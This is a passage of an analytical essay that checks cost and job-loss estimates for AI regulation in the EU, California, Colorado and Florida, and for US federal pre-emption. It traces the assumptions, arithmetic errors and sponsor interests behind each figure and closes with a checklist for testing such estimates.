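In late 2022, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues at the Italian consultancy Intellera calculated the cost of compliance for one imaginary company in several ways in *The AI Act*. The company sells AI, has 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue, and spends 15% of that revenue on research and development.

| Calculation | Cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
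| Renda and colleagues' method, applied to all revenue | €3,977,779 | 17.3% |
| The same method, applied to research and development only | €610,947 | 2.7% |
| Software subscriptions, compliance work and one conformity assessment | €301,200 | 1.3% |
| The same, with help from EU-funded advice centres | €229,444 | 1.0% |

The top row would require the equivalent of 71 full-time staff, nearly half the company. Pellegrino and colleagues argued that the method wrongly equates customers' spending on AI with the cost of developing it. Revenue also pays for customer support, consulting and sometimes hardware, which need little or no compliance work. This strong objection also applies to the EU-wide forecasts, because they start from customers' spending. If development were 15% of that spending everywhere, the €31 billion total would fall to under €5 billion before any other correction.

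Their preferred figure, €301,200, also has weaknesses. It consists of €146,400 for software, €138,000 for compliance work and €16,800 for a conformity assessment. They set the compliance work at 4% of the research budget, the middle of a 2–6% range that they attribute to "the evidence collected". Using the ends of that range gives a total of about €232,000 or €370,000.

Pellegrino and colleagues mistakenly priced the software item, a subscription to a quality management platform, at €71,400 a year. They took that figure from the 2021 study, where it covers the compliance officer's salary and the annual audit. A subscription would probably cost much less, but the company might still need the officer.

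The €301,200 estimate also excludes set-up costs and the cost of the risk management system that the Act requires. Adding the 2021 study's set-up costs for a 100-person company with no quality system (€180,000 to €293,000) would bring the first year to roughly €480,000 to €590,000. The €301,200 therefore does not contradict Mueller's €400,000, because it is mostly a yearly cost for a company that has already completed the set-up, whereas his figure includes set-up.

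### General-purpose models

For the largest AI models, the cost of compliance is very small compared with the cost of building them. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what the European Parliament's draft rules would cost the makers of such models. The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI governance, used the result to argue for stricter rules in the final negotiations. It combined staff time, interviews with experts at AI companies and evaluation organisations, and costs from industries such as cars and medical devices. The size of a model is measured here by the number of arithmetic operations in its training:

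| Training operations | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

For the smallest of these models, the €0.8 million consists of €362,500 for testing by the company's own staff, €101,162 for outside testing, and €360,000 for documents and a quality management system. The staff cost is based on five people working for three months on San Francisco salaries of €200,000 to €425,000 a year. At Renda and colleagues' €32 an hour, the same team would cost €78,000.

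Of the €360,000, €330,000 is the cost of a quality system, taken from the 2021 study. The estimate for companies such as OpenAI and Google therefore relies mostly on Cobbaert's figure for a 100-person medical device company. The Future Society acknowledged that general-purpose models are more complex, but reasoned that the draft's looser requirements for them would offset the added complexity.

Compliance's share of investment falls as models grow because The Future Society assumed that the company's own testing takes only a third longer for each tenfold increase in training. If testing grew in proportion to training instead, it would cost about €36 million for the largest model, still under 2% of the investment. The investment figure is also high because it counts the full price of chips that the company can reuse. Spreading the price of GPT-4's hardware over three models would raise its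 compliance share from 0.22% to about 0.6%. Direct compliance costs remain small under both changes.

This result might not hold if the launch were delayed, because the estimate leaves out the cost of delay. At an interest rate of 3% a year, keeping a €457 million investment idle for one month costs about €1.1 million, more than the estimate for all the compliance work on GPT-4. Renda and colleagues also omitted the cost of a late launch from their estimate for smaller firms, although they called it a major cost.

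The estimate is a poor guide to other companies' costs. It covers models that only six private companies were making at the time, and it is based on a draft that legislators did not adopt in that form. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model has a far smaller budget over which to spread the cost of a quality system.

### What companies have spent so far

Some AI rules already apply, including California's SB 53 and the EU's earliest duties, but very few records exist of what companies have spent on them. The closest is a survey of 15 people in *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a paper on how software teams turn legal duties into technical requirements. Of these, 47% spent less than ten hours a month working out which obligations applied to them and checking their compliance. They did this largely by hand, with checklists.

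Ten hours a month is 120 hours a year, or €3,840 at €32 an hour, much less than the 343 hours Renda and colleagues allowed for the timed tasks of one system. But the survey can't show that they overestimated. Its hours cover GDPR as well as the AI Act, leave out the work of changing products, and come from fifteen people's recollections rather than timesheets. Most of the organisations were also still in the early stages of preparing.

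Start-up funding doesn't settle the question either. appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, a study of German AI start-ups, finds that compliance costs are not yet reflected in their funding. Investors may expect the costs to be small, or they may just as well not have thought about duties that are still some way off.

A proper record would need companies to log their hours by task before and after the duties begin, and to note which tasks they were already doing. It would also need to include companies that abandoned AI projects. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose safety barriers kept halting production at night because animals set them off. It developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, looked at the Act's requirements and abandoned the project. Its compliance spending would be close to zero, even though it gave up a useful product because of the Act.

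### Cheaper compliance through AI

The 2021 estimates assume that people do the paperwork, and AI tools may have made that assumption out of date. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that no amount of manual work could keep future AI systems compliant at the necessary speed and scale, so developers will have to automate compliance. Small firms can already use tools such as the customised version of ChatGPT in *TESSA* (2026), which guides them through the AI Act.

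By the formula, the unit cost of €29,277 would fall by about €5,500, or 19%, if AI tools halved the 343 hours of timed tasks. If they also halved the part-time employee's 400 hours, it would fall by about €11,900 in total, or 41%. The second saving is harder to get, because that employee spends much of the time overseeing the system, which the law may require a person to do. At a higher wage of €64 an hour, halving all 743 hours would save almost €24,000 per system.

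Outside fees may not fall in the same way. Renda and colleagues expected a shortage of auditors to push prices up in the early years. Writing documents faster does not relieve that shortage, and could worsen it if companies submit longer files.

The time these tools save also depends on their accuracy, since a company that relies on a wrong answer may have to redo the work. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that there was no empirical baseline for what such tools provide, and uses 48 reports generated by the tools to assess how well they cover the Act's articles and match the law. Small firms have the most to gain from these tools because they often lack the legal expertise to interpret the Act. For the same reason, they are the least able to notice when a checker wrongly classifies their product as not high-risk.

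## From compliance bills to lost jobs and output

Coverage multiplied by unit cost gives the direct bill. Firms pay it by raising prices, accepting lower profits or cutting other spending, all of which affect people outside the firm. To estimate the total effect, economists often use a general-equilibrium model, a set of equations for a whole economy in which prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. One example is California's privacy rules, which had a first-year cost of $3.5 billion.

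### How the model works

A forecast of this kind takes four steps:

1. The economists start with a table of who paid whom in one year, covering each industry's purchases, wages, taxes and sales. Behnke and colleagues used 2022 data for California and merged 534 industries into 50.
2. They add equations for behaviour, such as how many customers leave when a price rises and how much firms invest when profits fall.
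3. They run the model without the rule to get a baseline. For California, this followed the state's own forecasts of growth and population.
4. They add the rule's costs and benefits and run the model again. The effect on jobs in any year is the difference between the two runs in that year.

An invented example shows the main ways compliance costs affect output and jobs. An industry sells $1 billion a year and employs 5,000 people, all in one state. A rule costs the industry $10 million a year, or 1% of sales. The industry passes 60% of that on to customers, so prices rise by 0.6%. If sales fall by 1.5% for every 1% rise in price, the industry sells 0.9% less and needs 45 fewer workers. Half of the $10 million pays for compliance staff, auditors and advisers in the state, which supports 40 jobs at $125,000 each.

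| Change | Jobs lost through lower sales | Jobs in compliance | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −45 | +40 | −5 |
| The industry passes on the whole cost | −75 | +40 | −35 |
| Customers can switch to rivals outside the state, so sales fall by 4% for every 1% rise in price | −120 | +40 | −80 |
| All the compliance money stays in the state | −45 | +80 | +35 |

In the bottom row, more people have jobs, but customers pay more for the same product plus whatever protection the rule provides. The job gain therefore doesn't mean that the rule makes the state richer.

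The example leaves out the $4 million that the industry doesn't pass on, which reduces profit and leaves owners with less to invest. It also leaves out the spending of people who gain or lose jobs, and companies that move their staff to another state. A general-equilibrium model can include all of these, but its result depends heavily on how it treats wages. If wages fall until everyone who wants a job has one, a rule eliminates almost no jobs but lowers pay.

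Tax revenue comes last. Behnke and colleagues applied constant average tax rates to the changes in income, sales and property.

### California's forecast

The figures below are differences from the baseline, as Behnke and colleagues and the California Department of Finance (2024) reported them.

| | 2027 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct benefits of the rules | $1.5 billion | $66.3 billion |
| Investment | −$31 billion | +$257 billion |
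| State output | −$27 billion | +$280 billion |
| State tax revenue | −$2.7 billion | +$6.1 billion |
| Jobs | −98,000 | +241,000 |

The worst year for jobs is 2030, with 126,000 fewer than in the baseline. By then, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024), the rules cost businesses about $800 million a year and bring benefits of $5.1 billion. Jobs probably fall anyway because companies that invested less in the early years have less equipment to work with later. The low in 2030 doesn't fit Behnke and colleagues' description of 2027 as by far the most adverse year.

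The most surprising step turns a $3.5 billion cost into a $31 billion fall in investment. If businesses paid the whole bill with money they would otherwise have invested, investment would fall by only $3.5 billion. Behnke and colleagues attributed the larger fall to investment responding to profit, which the costs reduce directly. Their technical appendix also assumes that firms are "myopic" and expect current conditions to continue, which probably adds to the effect. At a discount rate of 10%, a firm that pays $1 million once but expects to pay it every year forever would count it as a loss of about $10 million. But these rules would cost about 80% less in an average later year than in the first.

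The 2025 revision casts more doubt on the job figures. The California Privacy Protection Agency cut its estimate of the first-year cost by 64%, but cut its estimate of first-year job losses by only 6%, from 98,000 to 92,000. If job losses had fallen in proportion to the cost, they would have been about 35,000. Either the job estimate hardly depends on the compliance cost, or the agency didn't fully update it.

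The Department of Finance, which reviews these assessments, generally accepted the method in September 2024 but questioned several results. Behnke and colleagues had called the initial fall in investment small, although it was 5.5% of all investment in the state. The department asked them to explain that fall and the later rise of nearly 36%. It also noticed that their tax revenue percentages implied that the state collects about $2 trillion a year. They had put a gain of $6 billion at 0.3% of state revenue, but it is 2–3%.

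The department also found that the forecast's ratio of state output to tax revenue was about 10 to 1 in the early years and 46 to 1 by 2036, compared with a past average of 16 to 1. At 16 to 1, the first-year revenue loss would be about $1.7 billion instead of $2.7 billion, and the gain in 2036 would be about $17.5 billion instead of $6.1 billion. So correcting the ratio would make the rules look better for the state budget, provided the output figures were right.

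### The cybercrime behind the job gains

The forecast turns positive because of one benefit, avoided cybercrime. Behnke and colleagues reasoned that people and businesses who lose less to criminals spend more. Households account for 70% of demand and spend 70% of their money on services, so about half of the savings would go to industries that employ many people. Behnke and colleagues didn't put a value on any other benefit, such as less discrimination by software.

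They calculated the savings like this:

**avoided losses = reported losses × 5 × 12.6%**

The economists took the FBI's figures for losses reported from seven types of cybercrime in California from 2016 to 2023 and projected them forward to $105.2 billion in 2036. They multiplied this by five because the FBI had found that only about 20% of one ransomware gang's victims reported the crime. They then multiplied by 12.6%, because an IBM survey had found that data breaches cost that much more than average at organisations that complied poorly with existing security rules. The result for 2036 is $66.3 billion.

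Genest and Williams, the consultants hired by the California Chamber of Commerce, found an arithmetical error in the projection. Losses from business email compromise, in which criminals use hacked or faked work accounts to divert payments, rose by about 358% between 2016 and 2023. Behnke and colleagues divided this by eight years to get 44.8% a year, then compounded that rate into the future. Compounding 44.8% over the seven years from 2016 to 2023 would give a thirteenfold increase, but losses rose 4.6-fold, so the correct rate is 24.3% a year.

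The consultants are right about this. With corrected rates for all seven crimes, they put reported losses in 2036 at $9.2 billion, less than a tenth of the original figure. They estimated the resulting savings at $6.7 billion, although their own inputs give $5.8 billion. The other assumptions matter too:

| Assumptions | Savings in 2036 |
|---|---|
| Original forecast | $66.3 billion |
| Corrected growth rates | $5.8 billion |
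| The same, without multiplying by five for unreported crime | $1.2 billion |
| The same, with the rules half as effective (6.3%) | $0.6 billion |

After the first year, the 2024 version of the rules would have cost businesses about $0.7 billion a year on average. So correcting the error doesn't by itself make the rules a net loss, at least against direct compliance costs, but it makes the job gains very doubtful. Savings of $5.8 billion in 2036 would be close to the $5.1 billion forecast for 2030, the year with the largest projected job losses. Some of those losses would fade as investment recovered, but a gain of 241,000 jobs doesn't look achievable.

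Genest and Williams gave good reasons to doubt the other two assumptions. Ransomware made up only 1% of the losses in 2023, and the 20% is the share of crimes reported, not the share of losses. If victims mostly leave small losses unreported, multiplying reported losses by five overstates the total. As for the 12.6%, one of the studies Behnke and colleagues cited had found no evidence that strong security audits led to fewer successful attacks.

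The baseline is also implausible. In it, Californians lose $526 billion to these crimes in 2036, including unreported crime, or about 9% of the output the consultants project for the state. The consultants pointed out that businesses facing such losses would try to reduce them without new rules. The state's growth forecast presumably doesn't include losses that large, in which case the model adds savings to an economy that never lost the money.

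The consultants' own estimate of the harm to innovation is no better supported. They took a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise global output by 7%, applied it to California to get $400 billion a year by 2036, and argued that preventing even a small part of this gain would cost tens of billions. That would be true if the rules prevented 5% of the gain, but the consultants gave no evidence for any particular share.

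The California Privacy Protection Agency did not adopt the consultants' correction. In its 2025 final statement, it raised the tenth-year benefit from $66.3 billion to $111 billion, saying that benefits would keep growing once the audits were fully in place. Much of the increase comes from moving the forecast's tenth year from 2036 to 2037. Reported losses in the original forecast grow by an average of 52% a year, so one more year takes $66.3 billion to about $101 billion. The same shift explains why the ten-year benefit rose from $186 billion to $282 billion even though the agency had postponed many audits. Dropping 2027 ($1.5 billion) and adding 2037 ($111 billion) raises the total by about $110 billion, far more than the delay reduces it.

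### Two headlines from one forecast

In a single model run, the agency projects that its rules will reduce California employment by 126,000 jobs in 2030 and increase it by 241,000 in 2036. Someone who quotes only one of those years can therefore present the rules as either reducing or creating jobs.

Opponents of the rules focused on the years with job losses. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* gave the peak loss of 126,000 jobs but not the later gain, although it did say that the long-term benefits rested on an error. CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency’s Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation* warned of "more than 100,000 job losses over 10 years", which it attributed to the agency. This is misleading, because the agency forecast that the state would have more jobs by the end of the ten years with the rules than without them.

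On its official form, under the heading for jobs created and eliminated, the California Privacy Protection Agency entered 358,000 created in 2037 and 92,000 eliminated in 2028. Each figure is already a net difference from the baseline in its own year, so it would be wrong to subtract one from the other and conclude that the rules create 266,000 jobs. The 92,000 loss is also for the first year, which was not the worst year in the original forecast.

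The loss of 126,000 jobs is measured against a baseline that includes job growth, so some of it would be jobs that companies never created rather than layoffs. The first-year loss was less than half of 1% of employment in the state.

### Would the AI Act cut AI investment by a fifth?

Mueller also claimed that the deterrent effect of the AI Act's compliance costs would reduce AI investment in Europe by almost 20%. Unlike the California forecast, this needs no model of the whole economy, only two numbers:

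**fall in investment = rise in the cost of AI × responsiveness of investment to cost**

Responsiveness is the percentage by which investment falls when costs rise by 1%. Mueller's press release doesn't give a figure for it. If compliance adds 17% to the cost of every AI system, as Mueller assumes in his €31 billion total, a responsiveness slightly above 1 would cut investment by almost 20%.

A 2002 study of tax changes in nine rich countries by Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen found that a 10% fall in the cost of research and development raised spending on it by about 1% in the short run and nearly 10% in the long run. This implies a responsiveness of about 0.1 at first and 1 eventually. This is only indirect evidence about AI regulation, because a tax credit lowers the cost of all research, while an AI law raises the cost of particular products.

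The weaker number is the rise in cost, because the Act's main requirements cover only high-risk systems:

| Rise in the average cost of AI | Responsiveness of 0.1 | Responsiveness of 1 | Responsiveness of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (every system pays the full cost) | 1.7% | 17% | 34% |
| 1.7% (10% of systems pay the full cost) | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.45% (10% of systems pay the Commission's 4–5%) | less than 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

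To produce Mueller's result with 10% coverage, investment would have to fall by more than 10% for every 1% rise in cost. That response is more than ten times the long-run estimate from the tax study.

His two headline claims also conflict. The €31 billion total is 17% of European companies' forecast AI investment, so he assumes that they would invest just as much under the Act. If they invested 20% less, the compliance bill would fall to about €25 billion.

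Investment could fall slightly on average but sharply among start-ups. The cost of a quality management system is mostly fixed, so a firm planning its first high-risk product may face a bill of several hundred thousand euros before it sells anything. Such a firm either goes ahead with the product or gives it up, rather than investing 1.7% less. A responsiveness estimated from established companies' research budgets is therefore a poor guide to how many start-ups would give up.

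## Who pays for the estimate

Most inputs to a cost forecast have no single right value, so anyone who commissions a forecast can get a result that suits them without the forecaster using a false number.

### How an interest gets into a forecast

Take the invented rule on hiring software again. The best guess is that 1,000 firms will each pay an extra €30,000 a year, which makes €30 million, but the true number of firms could be anywhere from 500 to 2,000. A trade body that opposes the rule could make these choices one after another:

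| Choice | Running result |
|---|---|
| Use the top of the range, 2,000 firms | €60 million a year |
| Take the unit cost from a survey of members, who are larger than average and expect to pay €45,000 | €90 million a year |
| Report ten years, assuming that firms never find a cheaper way to comply | €900 million |

Its press release would probably leave out the benefits. If testing prevents €80,000 of harm a year at each of the same 2,000 firms, it would prevent €1.6 billion over the ten years.

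A ministry that wants the rule could assume 500 firms, decide that existing law already requires half of the extra work, and report the cost for a single year. That gives €7.5 million, and the two totals differ by a factor of 120.

Industry associations often survey their members for lobbying campaigns. In The Parliament Magazine, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DIGITALEUROPE reported that the association's members had seen their compliance costs rise by 13% in six years. The members presumably knew how the association would use their answers. Prices in the EU rose by more than 20% over roughly the same period, so unless the 13% is already adjusted for inflation, their compliance costs fell in real terms.

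### Agencies, campaigners and vendors

An agency that proposes a rule has a reason to want a low cost estimate. The Commission left the cost of human oversight by users out of its total for the AI Act, and California's privacy agency put coverage at 10% based on its own expertise.

Agencies estimate differently when they must comply themselves. California's AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, would have applied to the state government too. According to AEI's *The hidden price tag of California’s AI oversight bill*, the state's fiscal analysis found that the cost to its agencies could reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The privacy agency had estimated that its own automated-decision rules would cost all covered businesses about $0.4 billion over ten years. The bill demanded more, including outside audits for large users, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.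 An agency that expects to pay for a rule may estimate high because it wants a bigger budget or wants the bill to fail.

Campaign groups can make a cost look small by dividing it by something large. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules for general-purpose models, expressed €1.0 million of compliance work as 0.22% of the investment in GPT-4. For a start-up with an annual budget of €2 million, the same work would take up 50%.

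Compliance vendors gain when a law exists, and they also gain when people believe that complying by hand is expensive, because their own product then looks cheap. A vendor may therefore support a rule while publishing a high estimate of the cost of complying with it.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, tried to check whether officials underestimate costs. For *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (2025), Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with two sets of US rules. In the LessWrong version, Rinehart reported that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than official sources did. This is weak evidence because the models had no timesheets, and their agreement adds little because they were trained on much the same text.

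### What the funders' lists show

The Center for Data Innovation's *About the Center* describes its supporters only as a diverse range of corporations, foundations and individuals. *Our Supporters*, published by its parent body, ITIF, names everyone who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, except one anonymous donor. The list includes Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. It gives no amounts and is too recent to show who funded ITIF when Mueller wrote his paper in 2021. In July of that year, The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* reported that ITIF's board included employees of Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft.

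These companies may not want a high estimate. They already have compliance departments, and Mueller himself argued that the Act would favour established firms over newcomers. Still, they sell AI in Europe and would have to pay to comply.

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) paid for the review in which Genest and Williams, who work as Capitol Matrix Consulting, criticised California's privacy forecast. On its campaign page, CalChamber called the review "an independent analysis". It later commissioned the same firm to assess AB 566, another bill it opposed. Consultants who hope for repeat work have a reason to please the client, whatever the quality of a particular report.

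On the same page, CalChamber put the cost of the privacy rules at $14 billion over ten years "by CPPA's own estimates". The agency's published total was $9.7 billion. CalChamber may have multiplied the average it quotes, $1.08 billion a year, by ten and then added the first year's $3.5 billion. That would count the first year twice, because the average already includes it.

As a trade association, DIGITALEUROPE answers to its members and depends on them for income. The Commission paid for the study by Renda and colleagues. CEPS was defending its own work when it rebutted Mueller, though it accepted that reasonable academic arguments could put the cost of the final Act higher or lower than its own estimate.

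### Colorado: between 328 and 40,000 jobs

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, SB 24-205, in 2024. It covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as employment, lending and healthcare. Companies using such systems had to assess their impact and manage the risk of discrimination. The fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2024) dealt with the state's own budget, and its analysts could not estimate even the revenue from penalties.

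The best-known estimates of costs to businesses come from the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank that calls itself non-partisan and a leading voice for free enterprise. Grantable's *Common Sense Institute*, a profile based on tax filings, lists $4.7 million from 38 grantmakers between 2020 and 2025, including $1.4 million from the largest, the Adolph Coors Foundation. The largest listed funders are foundations, not AI companies, so any slant more likely reflects a general view of regulation than a stake in this law. But the filings don't cover every kind of donor.

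Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025), in *Unintended Costs*, ran several cases through REMI, a commercial model of regional economies. These are the results for 2030:

| Case | What the economists assumed | Jobs lost | GDP lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers, lowest | Venture capital grows 17% less | 328 | $61 million |
| AI developers, "more likely" | Venture capital grows 39.6% less | 764 | $143 million |
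| Personnel departments in most industries | $99.4 million of extra costs a year | 1,480 | $171 million |
| AI developers, highest | The technology sector adds 40% less to growth | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Six whole sectors | Production costs rise by 1% | about 40,000 | over $4 billion |

Both venture capital figures come from a study of European start-ups after GDPR took effect. In the fourth row, Young and colleagues applied the study's drop of about 40% in the money raised in an average deal to the growth contributed by Colorado's entire technology sector. By their own figures, venture capital equals about 1% of the state's GDP and technology about 20%. The number of jobs rises fortyfold, although most technology companies don't build software that decides who gets a loan.

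The 1% in the last row is also an assumption. The economists called it highly conservative and chose it partly because data were scarce. The personnel case allows a rough check. There, $99.4 million in costs leads to 1,480 lost jobs. At that ratio, losing 40,000 jobs would take about $2.7 billion in costs a year, though the ratio will vary by sector. California's agency put the first-year cost of its 2024 draft rules on automated decisions at $835 million, in an economy about seven times the size.

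To illustrate how the law would affect the six sectors, Young and colleagues listed tasks such as writing lesson plans with software and typing insurance claims into a database. Neither task involves making a decision about a person. In the same study, they wrote that most job-related tasks are unaffected.

Even the modest personnel case uses the top of its range. The economists thought the law might raise spending on personnel technology by 5% to 10%. They chose 10% because another study had found that most workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by language models, although that figure doesn't measure an increase in spending.

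Advocates then quoted the two largest results. In November 2025, Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cited losses of 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. Output includes all sales between businesses, so the output loss is much larger than the GDP loss from the same case. The Colorado Sun opinion piece *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) cited losses of $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce reposted it at the end of June 2026.

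By then Colorado had repealed the law, so nobody will be able to compare these forecasts with an outcome. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), legislators replaced it in May, weeks before it was due to take effect, with a lighter law that starts in January 2027.

### How an assumption became a projection

In 2025 the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, estimated that strict AI rules would cost the state $38 billion and 54,000 jobs a year. It used OG-USA, an open-source model of the American economy, and adjusted the results to Florida. The institute assumed that the rules would make businesses 1% less efficient and individual workers less productive, high earners most of all. Much of the estimated loss, which is nearly 2% of Florida's output, was therefore built into the model's assumptions.

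The institute gave as an example of the rules it had in mind a digital provenance bill that would have required AI tools to make available data on where generated content came from. It's hard to see how this requirement could make every business in the state 1% less efficient.

The size of the loss is also hard to reconcile with forecasts of what AI will add. Crisafulli (2026), writing for the same institute a year later, cited a projection that AI would add $81 billion to $121 billion to Florida's economy by 2035. Even if that is a yearly gain, rules costing $38 billion would have to eliminate about a third to a half of it, starting a decade earlier, when the gain was much smaller.

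Young and colleagues ran the Common Sense Institute's 1% fall in productivity through their own model to estimate the effect on Colorado, and noted that the figure was only an assumption. Crenshaw and Richards then wrote that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity in Colorado resulting from the law". Although nobody had measured a fall in productivity, they applied the 1% figure to the whole country and estimated a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030.

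Their other national estimate is 92,000 jobs, assuming that a Colorado-style law in every state would slow small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17%. They did not explain how they got 0.17%. The two estimates are for the same policy but differ almost eightfold.

### The patchwork and the $600 billion

Advocates used these figures in a larger debate over whether Congress should pre-empt state AI laws, meaning pass a law that overrides them. Supporters of pre-emption argue that following different state rules is expensive.

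Crenshaw and Richards wrote that a company operating nationwide is in effect bound by the strictest state law. If so, it complies once, and each further state that copies Colorado's law adds little to its costs. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), instead described companies building 50 separate compliance programmes. A company will choose whichever approach is cheaper, so an estimate shouldn't include the cost of both.

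Both sources also relied on the number of bills. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Wagener used a National Conference of State Legislatures database to count 1,134 bills and 131 new laws in 2025. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports that researchers who checked that database found nearly 400 of its 1,500 bills had nothing to do with AI. They counted 175 AI laws in all of 2020 to 2025. Many state laws cover narrow subjects such as deepfakes, and Young and colleagues reported that only four states had a broad framework law.

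Another rebuttal, Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, points out that almost every other consumer industry, including car making, has coped with local rules. That shows companies can operate under a patchwork of rules, but not how much it costs them.

Wagener put a price on pre-emption twice in 2025, first in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) and then six months later:

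| Gain to the federal budget over ten years | May | November |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper contracts with professional firms | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra tax revenue from growth | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The tax figure rose mainly because Wagener changed how he added up the growth. In May he counted the same $120 billion of extra GDP every year. In November he had the extra GDP growing from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035, which is more sensible because each year's growth builds on the last.

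Both versions have the same serious problem. For the November version, Wagener took a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and credited the entire gain to pre-emption. CCIA presents this as cautious because Penn Wharton's forecast is the lowest of the four it lists. But the calculation is valid only if AI would add nothing to the economy until 2035 under state laws. Wagener himself claims only that fragmentation would push most of the benefits beyond the ten years. He also cites evidence that American workers who use AI are already 15% more productive on average, even with the patchwork of state laws in place.

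If a fifth of the gain depended on pre-emption, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion. A fifth may be too high or too low, and Wagener offered no evidence for any share. For the savings on contracts, he assumed pre-emption would raise AI use by only 20%.

CFO Dive reported the $600 billion estimate and noted that the association lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show where the calculation goes wrong.

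### The €31 billion in later advocacy

Four and a half years after CEPS called the €31 billion estimate for the AI Act grossly exaggerated, it appeared in the headline of Bonefeld-Dahl's article in The Parliament Magazine. The body of the article instead gives DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate for the Act, €3.3 billion a year. At that rate, costs would take more than nine years to reach €31 billion.

Mueller's claims that compliance could reduce AI investment by 20% and take up to 40% of a small firm's profits also appear in the text without his name. The Next Web quoted him as pairing the 40% with a cost of €400,000, which implies a firm with a profit of €1 million. Bonefeld-Dahl raised the cost to as much as €600,000 but kept the 40%, although €600,000 would be 60% of the same firm's profit.

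ACT | The App Association (2025) also used the percentage behind the €31 billion in the American debate. It warned small businesses about state laws by citing an "EU-funded study" in which compliance makes up 17.22% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. Unlike Mueller, the association limited the figure to regulated systems. But 17.22% is the cost of meeting five European requirements for a firm that has done none of the work. American state laws have different requirements, and many are much less demanding.

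### Does funding change the result?

The clearest evidence that sponsorship goes with favourable results comes from medicine, where researchers can compare hundreds of similar studies. In 2006 Chaim Bell and colleagues reviewed 494 studies of whether health treatments were worth their price. After adjusting for other differences, they found that industry-funded studies had two to three times the odds of reporting a cost below the usual thresholds for good value.

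Public bodies may have a similar problem. In *Fifty Shades of QE* (2021), Brian Fabo, Martina Jančoková, Elisabeth Kempf and Ľuboš Pástor compared research on central banks' bond-buying programmes. Economists employed by central banks found larger effects on output than university economists did, and the central bank economists who reported larger effects tended to have better careers. An agency's staff are in a fairly similar position when they assess the agency's own rule.

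Neither study shows that sponsors tamper with results. Drug companies may pay mostly for studies of drugs that already look good. Likewise, a trade body will commission a forecast for a law it expects to be expensive, and will probably not publish a forecast that shows low costs. Published industry estimates could then be too high on average even if every analyst were honest.

There is a good case for using industry estimates anyway, because only companies know how many hours their engineers spend on documentation, and agencies that don't ask them have to guess. But outsiders can't check those hours. Publishing them task by task, without company names, would make them much easier to check, but few of the AI estimates include this breakdown.

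Knowing who paid for an estimate also doesn't show whether its arithmetic is right. Genest and Williams, paid by opponents of California's rules, were correct that the agency had compounded cybercrime losses at the wrong rate. The Next Web dismissed Mueller's paper as "fuzzy, cherry-picked math" and supported this mainly with the names on ITIF's board, which don't show whether his total was right. Two months later, CEPS more usefully showed that he had applied the cost of high-risk systems to all AI. Funding is a good reason to check an estimate more carefully, starting with the assumptions that help the sponsor, but it doesn't justify skipping the check.

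### Tests for any estimate

Most of these tests require only a calculator and the text of the law. They can be tried on a claim by Crenshaw and Richards, who wrote that California's privacy rules would cost small businesses in the state nearly $16,000 a year, that 29.2 million small businesses elsewhere would also face significant costs, and that a coffee shop owner would hesitate to use AI.

1. Multiply the cost per firm by the number of firms. If all 29.2 million paid $16,000, the bill would be $467 billion a year. The agency's estimate for the adopted rules is $4.8 billion over ten years.
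2. Look up who is covered. The privacy law applies only to businesses that have revenue in the tens of millions of dollars or that trade heavily in personal data. Hardly any coffee shops qualify.
3. Separate the costs that have nothing to do with AI. The $16,000 includes the cybersecurity requirements.
4. Turn percentages into money. A 1% rise in production costs sounds trivial, but a hospital that spends $500 million a year would pay $5 million, every year, to comply with one law on AI decisions.
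5. Find the document in which somebody first calculated the number, and see whether its authors measured it or assumed it. Look there too for the cases that nobody quotes.
6. Ask what the estimate implies would happen without the rule, or without its repeal. If the answer is that AI adds nothing to the economy for ten years, the total is far too high.
7. Check the date of the law. The impact assessments and risk policies that Young and colleagues priced are gone from Colorado's new law, so their 40,000 jobs can't be used to argue about the one that takes effect in January.

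## How past cost forecasts have compared with outcomes

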